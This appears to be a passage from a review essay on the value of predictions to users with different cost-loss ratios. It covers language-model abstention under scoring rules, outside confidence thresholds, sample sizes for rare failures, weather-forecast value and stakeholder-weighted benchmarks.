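| **DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking** | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0.77 | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| **Qwen3-Next, thinking** | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The outside threshold improved the scores of all ten models in the study. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The failure to act is clear, but the claim about useful information is weaker for this set of questions, because even with the outside threshold, every model scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

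Some of the improvement probably comes from answering fewer questions rather than from better choices about which to answer. At a penalty of 10 the threshold is already 0.91, well above GPT-5-nano's average confidence of 0.51, so the rule rejects most of the model's answers and brings its score close to 0. Qwen3-Next gained less because its stated confidence was very high even though most of its answers were wrong. Across the ten models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points, which is too large for any threshold to protect a user who takes the stated probabilities at face value.

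### Responding to the wording instead of the threshold

If a model abstains more when given a scoring rule, it may be applying the threshold or only responding to the permission to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separates these explanations. The study covers 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

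Moon used Kalai and colleagues' abstention-reward wording with and without an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows average abstention on 500 short factual questions.

| Stated threshold | Without the additional line | With the additional line |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4% | 54% |
| **0.5** | 24% | 93% |
| **0.75** | 20% | 91% |
| **0.9** | 19% | 92% |

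At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, show a similar pattern. Abstention can't rise much from 93%, but in four of these models it was between 38% and 66% with the line, and it still rose by at most 3.4 points.

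Smaller changes in wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. With the threshold at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that compares a fixed estimate of its chance of being right with the threshold might answer a question at 0.5 and decline it at 0.9, but it would never do the reverse. Without the additional line, the checkpoints made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise, and stating the threshold could have changed a model's estimate.

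In another test, the prompt included the model's own earlier answer and a stated probability that it was correct, for example 70%. A model that applies the rule should give that answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They scored 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract.

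Two of the other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when the prompt supplied the probability. On ordinary questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points. They could partly apply the rule to a probability in the prompt but didn't apply it to their own uncertainty.

Kim and Jung, in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining was always best. According to Moon, instructing the models to abstain changed their behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. In that study, a wrong answer lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points and a right answer earned 4, so the confidence thresholds for answering were 0.11, 0.2 and 0.33. A model that believed it had a 50% chance of being right should have answered at all three penalties. The test therefore gives little evidence about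 users with high thresholds.

### Larger models that do respond

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used SimpleQA questions, each with four possible answers, to test GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion.

The researchers first measured each model's confidence without letting it abstain, then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. The earlier confidence predicted which questions the models would decline, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of other predictors, such as the kind of question or how easy the answer was to look up.

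An experiment on Gemma suggests that the model's confidence causes its decision to answer or abstain. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on new ones. Gemma abstained less when they boosted this confidence signal and more when they suppressed it. In the final part of the study, the researchers prompted the models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

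That response is in the right direction but inaccurate. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, one of them correct, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated model would never abstain at that threshold. The researchers also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time when it had the option, so the results describe models that were already willing to abstain.

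Size may explain part of the difference from the 3-to-8-billion-parameter checkpoints, but RiskEval also included large models. The instructions may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and then compare it with the threshold. RiskEval stated a penalty, which a model has to convert into a threshold first. Moon cites an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when the prompt broke the task into similar steps. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with penalties and abstention rewards in a small comparison.

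### A threshold outside the model

A provider can apply the threshold t in separate software instead of relying on the model to decide when to abstain. The model always answers, the software estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the user sees the answer only if that chance exceeds t. As with weather forecasts, this depends on how well calibrated the estimates are.

Moon tested a version of this on the 12 checkpoints. In a new conversation, the model judged whether its own answer was true or false. The software read the model's probability for "true" and corrected it using questions with known answers. The table compares the result with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. V is calculated here from the average scores, relative to not using the model.

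| Threshold | Answered, own decisions | V, own decisions | Answered, outside threshold | V, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 7% | 0.11 | 46% | 0.39 |
| **0.75** | 9% | 0.07 | 17% | 0.10 |
| **0.9** | 8% | −0.11 | 4% | 0.02 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 0.5. At 0.75, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 0.9, neither method gave users much value, because the models could rarely answer with that much certainty.

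The outside threshold had an advantage in these figures because the correction used questions from the same collections as the test. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and half from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. When the correction was based on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the software answered 29% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below both always abstaining and the models' own decisions.

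A correction based on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA but did no harm, and at a threshold of 0.5 it beat the models' own decisions. Without any correction, an outside threshold of 0.75 scored 0.65 under the abstention-reward rule, less than the 0.75 for abstaining every time.

The correction doesn't need much data if users' questions are similar to the ones used to make it. For the final version of OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, 100 questions with known answers were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough. A provider's harder problem is that users' questions may not be similar, and users with the highest thresholds lose the most when the correction is wrong.

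### Training models to respond

Moon also tried to train the final version of OLMo 3 to answer when its corrected chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The training examples used only two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9.

The result didn't generalise well. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which wasn't used in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%. How often it answered also depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 to more than 90%.

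Training on four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it scored higher than always abstaining would at 0.4 and 0.6, two thresholds it wasn't trained on. It still had no value at 0.75. The same short instruction also still made it answer nearly everything, so a user who asks for brief replies could lose the protection of abstention without knowing it.

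The two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.05 to 0.09. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't inevitable.

Another possibility is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of giving it examples to copy. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried four versions of it on Qwen3-14B. They found no consistent gains from varying the penalty with the stated threshold instead of keeping it fixed. Each run used only 504 training questions, so the experiment doesn't rule out gains from longer training.

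The researchers had more success with a separate selector, a version of the model trained only to judge whether an answer was correct. On TriviaQA, they compared it with an outside threshold on the original model's corrected confidence, averaging over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

| | Questions answered | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model's confidence** | 20.2% | 23.0% |
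| **Trained selector** | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions and made fewer errors. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it also did better than the original confidence but scored below always abstaining. Terven and colleagues had calibrated it only on TriviaQA, so the low score looks like the same transfer problem that Moon found.

Another approach trains the model to state more useful confidence levels and lets the user choose the threshold. Existing methods often reward stated confidence with a version of the Brier score. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue that in practice this reward pushes confidence towards 0 or 1, so the model no longer separates its safest answers from those that are merely likely.

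Their method, CARE, rewards confidence relative to other answers:

1. The model answers a batch of questions and states its confidence in each answer.
2. The training program ranks the answers by confidence.
3. For each of several acceptable error rates, it finds the cut-off that accepts as many answers as possible without exceeding that rate.
4. It rewards the model for placing right answers above each cut-off and wrong answers below it.

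The main measure is the share of questions a model can answer while keeping errors among the accepted answers to 5%. On mathematics, CARE raised this share to 42.4%, from 0.8% for a method that uses a Brier-type reward. With training on questions about Wikipedia articles, CARE raised the share on other kinds of question from 12.3% to 23.6%.

These gains are large, but they don't translate directly into value for a user with a threshold of 0.95. A set of answers with an average error rate of 5% can include some that this user should reject. For example, if 90 answers are each 99% likely to be right and 10 are each 59% likely, the expected error rate is 5%, but the last ten fall below the threshold. Like potential value, the measure also uses the cut-off that works best on the test answers themselves.

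A provider could instead train a separate model for each level of stakes. Moon reports that Mohamadi and colleagues found that one model trained for several penalties responded only weakly, while models that each specialised in one penalty beat an outside threshold when penalties were high. Training separate models gives up the advantage of having one model for everyone, and the provider would need to know which penalties its users face.

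### Comparing models in dollars

V leaves out two things that affect the choice of a language model: the price of running it, and what an abstention costs in practice. An abstention rarely ends the matter, because the user may have to ask an expert or look up the answer. If all of these have prices, a user can compare models by their total expected cost per question:

total cost = running cost + (chance of a wrong answer × cost of a mistake) + (chance of abstaining × cost of an abstention)

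Suppose a company can choose between a small model, a large model, and the large model with an option to abstain. When the model abstains, an employee answers the question correctly for $2.

| | Running cost | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | $0.001 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| **Large model** | $0.05 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| **Large model with abstention** | $0.05 | 82% | 2% | 16% |
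| **Employee answers everything** | $2.00 | 100% | 0% | – |

The best choice changes with the cost of a mistake. The cheapest option in each column is in bold.

| Total cost per question | Mistake costs $0.10 | Mistake costs $1 | Mistake costs $10 | Mistake costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | **$0.02** | $0.20 | $2.00 | $200.00 |
| Large model | $0.06 | **$0.15** | $1.05 | $100.05 |
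| Large model with abstention | $0.37 | $0.39 | **$0.57** | $20.37 |
| Employee answers everything | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | **$2.00** |

The small model is cheapest when a mistake costs less than $0.49, even though the large model makes half as many errors. Between $0.49 and $4, the company should use the large model and accept every answer. Abstention saves money between $4 and about $82, and above that the company should use no model.

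The change at $4 follows from the cost-loss ratio. Half of the answers that the large model withholds would have been wrong, so paying $2 to replace each one is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $4, which means a ratio below 0.5. At $0.49, the savings from making one fewer mistake in every ten questions equal the large model's extra running cost, so that change does not depend on abstention.

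## Estimating value at extreme ratios and the limits of the cost-loss model

Users with very low cost-loss ratios lose the most from a miss and are the hardest to test a model for. A user with a ratio of 0.01 should go unprotected after a "no" only if events follow fewer than 1% of "no" outputs. Misses near that rate are so rare that a test of ordinary size may contain none, even if the model is unsafe for this user.

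### How many cases a low-ratio user needs

Suppose a model has given n "no" outputs and no event followed any of them. If events really follow a "no" with frequency π, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − π)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit on π is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05, so π ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies the same formula to side effects in small medical trials. A user needs the limit to be below their own ratio, and the table gives about how many "no" cases that takes.

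| Cost-loss ratio | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| **0.01** | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| **0.004** | 748 | 1,185 | 1,572 |
| **0.001** | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The M62 record has four frosts after 42 forecasts of no frost, so the upper limit on the chance of frost after such a forecast is about 0.20, well above the highway authority's ratio of 0.125. Even with no missed frosts, the limit would have been 0.07, far too high for the institution facing closure by snow. To bring the limit down to its ratio of 0.004, the institution would need 748 "no" forecasts without a miss, or more than 12 winters at 60 a winter. It would actually need more, because neighbouring nights often share the same weather.

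A safe model can also fail the test. If events follow 0.5% of "no" outputs, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 should rely on the model, but the chance of seeing no misses in 299 "no" cases is only 22%. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 1,900 "no" cases and must allow up to 12 misses.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether a language model produces harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also arrives at 299 trials for a rate of 1%, and a benchmark of 520 prompts easily exceeds that number. But if the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 results with no harmful output multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

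Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes even more data. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculated that estimating a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error one-tenth that size takes about 10 million runs. To reduce this number, they turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each and used early samples to find which names and numbers tended to produce errors. On one template, 82% of a model's errors came from questions containing the fraction 2/7. They then sampled error-prone questions more often and gave them less weight in the final estimate to compensate. This took up to 156 times fewer runs than sampling every variant equally.

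Two of the models had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same template when each gave the majority answer from 16 attempts. Both are more than 99.9% accurate, but a user with a ratio of 0.0004 should accept the first model's answers and reject the second's, unless they can tell which questions cause errors.

The method requires a tester who can generate inputs at will and knows how often each one occurs in use. Weather forecasters can't use it because they can't produce more snowy nights. Software developers can also prove that part of a program never fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covered 99.9% of the inputs, three million such runs on the rest would be enough.

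### Confidence bands and thresholds chosen in hindsight

A few misses can change V a lot at low cost-loss ratios. If model A missed one more of its 100 events, V would fall by 0.01 for a user with a ratio of 0.1, by 0.05 for one with a ratio of 0.02 and by 0.28 for one with a ratio of 0.004.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) works through an invented example of a model that helps doctors decide which men need a prostate biopsy. The model is tested on 600 men, about a quarter of whom have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying every man, which gives a V of about 0.12. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of showing that this difference is statistically significant. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably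 not be enough. The model spares fewer men a biopsy at lower thresholds, so the comparison depends on a small part of the sample.

Vickers and colleagues also warn against comparing separate confidence bands. A sample that happens to have fewer cancers lowers both the model's curve and the curve for treating everyone, so the band should be drawn around the difference between them. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, found that the band around its best-looking model overlapped the curves of five others. It sensibly advised caution, but the overlap doesn't show whether the model is better, because all six curves come from the same patients.

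That study drew its uncertainty band by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the recorded cases. Bootstrapping fails for the most extreme users. If a record contains no misses, neither will any resample, so the band will show no uncertainty about the miss rate, which matters most to these users.

Vickers and colleagues don't think a model has to pass a significance test before doctors use it. They argue that a doctor has to do something with the next patient, and that the best choice is the one with the highest expected benefit, however small the advantage. Uncertainty is then a reason for more research. This is convincing in general, but at extreme ratios the raw frequency is a poor guide to expected benefit. After 300 cases without a miss, the raw frequency of misses is zero, which would lead a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.001 to stop protecting. A user with the same ratio who had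 started by treating every frequency as equally likely would estimate 1/302, or 0.33%, and keep protecting. That user would need about 1,000 cases without a miss before going unprotected, which is still fewer than the 2,995 needed for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.001.

Studies of potential value choose each user's threshold on the test data. This can make a worthless model appear to have some value on average, because one of its thresholds will sometimes beat the no-model policy by luck. Choosing thresholds on one set of cases and scoring them on another avoids this bias. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, also tried setting the threshold equal to each user's cost-loss ratio, and their river forecasts still came close to the best possible value.

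### Which repairs keep the formula

More data can't correct a wrong model of the user. Most of the cost-loss model's assumptions can be repaired, but only some repairs keep the formula for V in terms of the hit rate, the false alarm rate, the base rate and a ratio.

| Assumption that fails | Repair | Formula for V |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection prevents the whole loss** | Divide the cost by the preventable loss | Holds |
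| **Users care only about average expense** | Replace money with utility | Holds |
| **There are only two actions** | Compare total expense or utility directly | Fails |
| **Costs are the same in every case** | Add up expenses case by case | Usually fails |
| **Users can always protect** | Protect in the likeliest cases | Fails |
| **All users face the same base rate** | Use each user's own o, H and F | Holds |
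| **Users know their ratio** | Ask about preferences, or use a range | Holds |
| **Users always heed warnings** | Include the chance that they comply | Usually fails |

Where the formula fails, one can still calculate V, but only from the expenses in each case, by dividing the actual saving by the possible saving.

### Partial protection and risk aversion

Suppose protection costs $10 and reduces a $100 loss to $40. Only $60 is preventable, so the user should protect when the probability exceeds 10/60, or 0.167, instead of 0.1. Richardson gives a general version of the ratio that covers this case and also allows the cost of protection to depend on whether the event happens:

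β = (C₁₂ − C₂₂) / (C₂₁ − C₂₂ + C₁₂ − C₁₁)

The first subscript is 1 if the user protects and 2 if not, and the second is 1 if the event happens and 2 if not. The formula for V is the same with β in place of α, because the user pays the unpreventable part of the loss under every policy, including perfect foresight. For this user, model A's value is 0.52, compared with 0.60 if protection were complete.

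A similar change handles risk aversion. Richardson assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, paying nothing, and 0 to the worst, suffering the full loss. If U(C) is the utility of paying for protection, the user should protect when the probability exceeds 1 − U(C). This threshold replaces α in the formula, and V then measures a share of utility instead of money. Richardson adds that the utilities must not change over time, as they would for a business that became more cautious after each loss.

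Risk aversion can turn a user with a moderate ratio into an extreme one. Laugesen and colleagues use a standard utility function with a coefficient A for the strength of the aversion. With that function, the threshold is:

(e^(AC) − 1) / (e^(AL) − 1)

For a loss of 1 and a protection cost of 0.1, the threshold falls from 10% for a risk-neutral user to 6.1% at a moderate level of risk aversion (A = 1) and 0.44% at the highest level considered (A = 5). A user at the highest level would need about 680 clean "no" cases, compared with 29 for a risk-neutral user. Ratios calculated from financial records may therefore understate how many users need very low miss rates.

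### Several actions and varying costs

A dam operator decides how much water to release, not just whether to protect. Laugesen and colleagues developed relative utility value for decisions like this. For each forecast, the method finds the amount of spending with the highest expected utility, then uses the flow that occurred to calculate the result. Relative utility value has the same scale as V and equals V when the damage is all or nothing, the user is risk-neutral, the forecast is a plain yes or no, protection is complete, and the baseline is the historical base rate.

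They tested it on forecasts for a gauge on the Murray River in Australia. In the second week of the forecast, a user with a ratio above 0.6 would have lost money on a yes-or-no decision about whether the flow would be in its top 10%. The same user would have gained from the forecasts when choosing among five levels of flow or adjusting spending continuously. Treating a graded decision as a yes-or-no one would have led this user to reject useful forecasts.

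Costs can also vary from case to case. If users know the costs in advance, they can apply the action rule to each case. Evaluating the model is harder because the result depends on which events it misses. Suppose protection costs $10, but 10 of the 100 events in model A's record would cause a loss of $1,000 instead of $100. Missing one of those 10 events would then cost as much as missing ten of the others.

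| Severe events among model A's 30 misses | Expense of following model A | V |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | $4,600 | 0.60 |
| **3** | $7,300 | 0.30 |
| **10** | $13,600 | −0.40 |

The base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in every row. With the average loss of $190, the ordinary formula gives 0.30, which is correct only if the model is as likely to miss a severe event as any other. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* likewise finds that assumptions about compounding losses and prevention costs can substantially change conclusions based on forecast skill alone. It finds that in some southern European cities, ECMWF's conventional model is more valuable when protection is cheap relative to the possible loss, and ECMWF's AI model is more valuable when protection is more expensive.

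### Limited capacity, base rates and unknown ratios

A user who can protect only a few times should reserve protection for the most likely events. Suppose a user of model B has a ratio of 0.1 and a $100 loss but can protect only 60 times in 1,000 cases. Protecting whenever the model gives 60% or 90% saves $3,900, down from $5,400 without the limit. Yet V rises from 0.60 to 0.72, because the perfect foresight used for comparison is also limited to 60 protections. In practice the user might save less, since they would have to decide on each case without knowing whether a more dangerous one would follow.

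Differences in base rates are easier to handle if the hit rate (H) and false alarm rate (F) stay the same. For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, Model A has a V of 0.60 where the event happens in 10% of cases and −0.40 where it happens in 1%, so a provider can't give both users the same value curve. H and F may also change from place to place, for instance if the rarer events are milder and harder to detect. In that case, the provider needs separate test data.

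Many users don't know their costs and losses. Richardson suggests asking them to choose between paying for protection and accepting a stated chance of the worst outcome. The chance at which they find the two options equally acceptable is their threshold, and it already includes their aversion to risk. Users who can give only a range of thresholds can check whether V is positive throughout it.

### Warnings that people stop heeding

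The cost-loss model assumes that people act on a warning whenever it is in their interest. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, considers what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people less willing to respond. It puts the cost of sending six villagers to check on the flock at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. At that ratio, the boy in Aesop's fable should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings might then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

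In the model, the forecaster issues a warning when the probability exceeds w, and a fraction q of people comply. If forecast probabilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the saving from warnings, per unit of loss, is:

q × [(1 − w²)/2 − α(1 − w)]

The first term in the bracket is the loss that full compliance would prevent, and the second is what protection would cost. If q doesn't depend on w, the best warning threshold is α, as usual. Roulston and Smith then assume that compliance rises with the threshold, because higher thresholds produce fewer false alarms:

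q = w^λ

Here λ measures intolerance of false alarms. With λ = 1 and a very small α, the saving is w(1 − w²)/2, which is greatest at w = 1/√3, or about 58%. This is close to the 60% that the UK's severe weather warning service used for early warnings.

Milder intolerance also has a large effect. With λ = 0.2 and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold is about 0.30. Only 40% of people would heed warnings issued at a threshold of 0.01, but 79% would at 0.30, and raising the threshold would cut the average expense by about half.

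The case for a high threshold is weaker for rare events. When Roulston and Smith made high forecast probabilities rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold reduced the average expense by less than 5%. Those users respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can rarely give. The model therefore offers only limited support for a 60% threshold for extreme weather.

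Roulston and Smith had no data on λ, and they note that people's decisions also depend on their neighbours. With a higher threshold, users who would have acted on a small probability also miss warnings. Publishing the probability alongside the warning would help them.

### Ways to report value to many users

A provider must choose how to summarise a model's value to all its users. The table shows four summaries for models A and D, whose value curves cross at a ratio of 0.27. The averages are shares of the total possible saving, assuming that users' ratios are evenly spread and their potential losses are equal.

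| Summary | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over all ratios** | −0.33 | 0.23 |
| **Average over ratios from 0.05 to 0.20** | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| **Range of ratios with positive V** | 0.036–0.44 | 0.063–0.82 |
| **V of the worst-off user from 0.05 to 0.20** | 0.27 | −0.28 |

Model D does best on the average over all ratios and the width of the positive range, and model A does best on the other two measures. Readers can't tell from model D's bounded average of 0.32 that the user at 0.05 would be better off without it.

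The range of cost-loss ratios with positive V shows which users a model can help but not how much, and a user just inside the range gains almost nothing. The lowest V of any user shows whether the model harms anyone within the chosen limits on the ratio, but it leaves out the value to everyone else and often depends on the ratio with the least data. Without those limits, it is useless for a yes-or-no model that misses any events, because V falls without bound as the ratio approaches zero.

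The full curve contains the information behind all four summaries, as long as it includes negative values. But it doesn't show how many users are at each ratio or how much they stand to lose. Suppose 990 users have a ratio of 0.3 and a potential loss of $1,000 each, while 10 users have a ratio of 0.05 and a potential loss of $1 million each. Over 1,000 cases, switching from model A to model D saves the larger group about $3.3 million and costs the smaller group about $245 million. The switch therefore helps 99% of users but causes a net loss of about $242 million. In other cases, a total in money could hide the ruin of many small users behind one large user's gain. The curve is much more useful next to a table of the number of users and their total potential losses in each range of ratios.

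The distance from the value curve to 1 doesn't show how much a better model could add. *Interpreting relative utility for probabilistic predictions* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the example of five patients who each have a 20% risk of an event that one of them then experiences. At a treatment threshold of 10%, a model that correctly gives all five a 20% risk leads to treating everyone. Its V is 0, because everyone would also be treated without the model. A V of 1 would require knowing which patient was going to experience the event. The risk estimates are already correct, so raising V would require new information about the patients.

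### Benchmarks weighted by stakeholders

A single ranking of models requires weights for the different users. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes getting them from the people a system affects:

1. Each group of stakeholders judges hypothetical systems that differ in, say, error rate, speed and ease of interpretation.
2. A statistical method called conjoint analysis estimates how much the group values each property.
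3. A formula converts these values into weights on the benchmark's metrics.
4. The benchmark's designer multiplies each group's weights by the importance of the group and adds them up.

The weights can change as preferences change. Waggoner reports no experiments and leaves conflicts between groups for later work. Waggoner also bases each metric's weight on the sum of the values a group assigns to all of the metric's possible levels, but conjoint studies often scale those values to sum to zero, which would give every metric the same weight. The difference between the values of the best and worst levels would be a better measure.

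Averaging the groups' weights can also hide a conflict between them. Suppose half of the users have a ratio of 0.05, half have a ratio of 0.5, and all have the same potential loss. For yes-or-no models, their average excess expense equals that of one user with a ratio of 0.275. Models A and D are almost tied at that ratio, so the benchmark would rate them about equal, even though model D harms the first group and model A harms the second.

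Someone also has to decide how important each group is. Waggoner mentions population size and institutional priority as possible bases, and they could give very different answers. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, avoids the problem at first by assuming one impartial decision-maker. This person rates how acceptable errors of various sizes are, and a regression turns the ratings into a loss function. When decision-makers disagree, Coleman sees no unique way to combine their preferences, and cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a few mild conditions all at once. Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle when every loss is in dollars, because dollars can be added, but adding them means a dollar counts the same for a struggling farm as for an airline.

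Coleman also suggests ranking the models under several loss functions. If the rankings agree, the exact weights don't matter. For cost-loss users, the rankings are certain to agree under any weights only if the models' value curves don't cross. If the curves cross, someone has to decide whose losses count for more.
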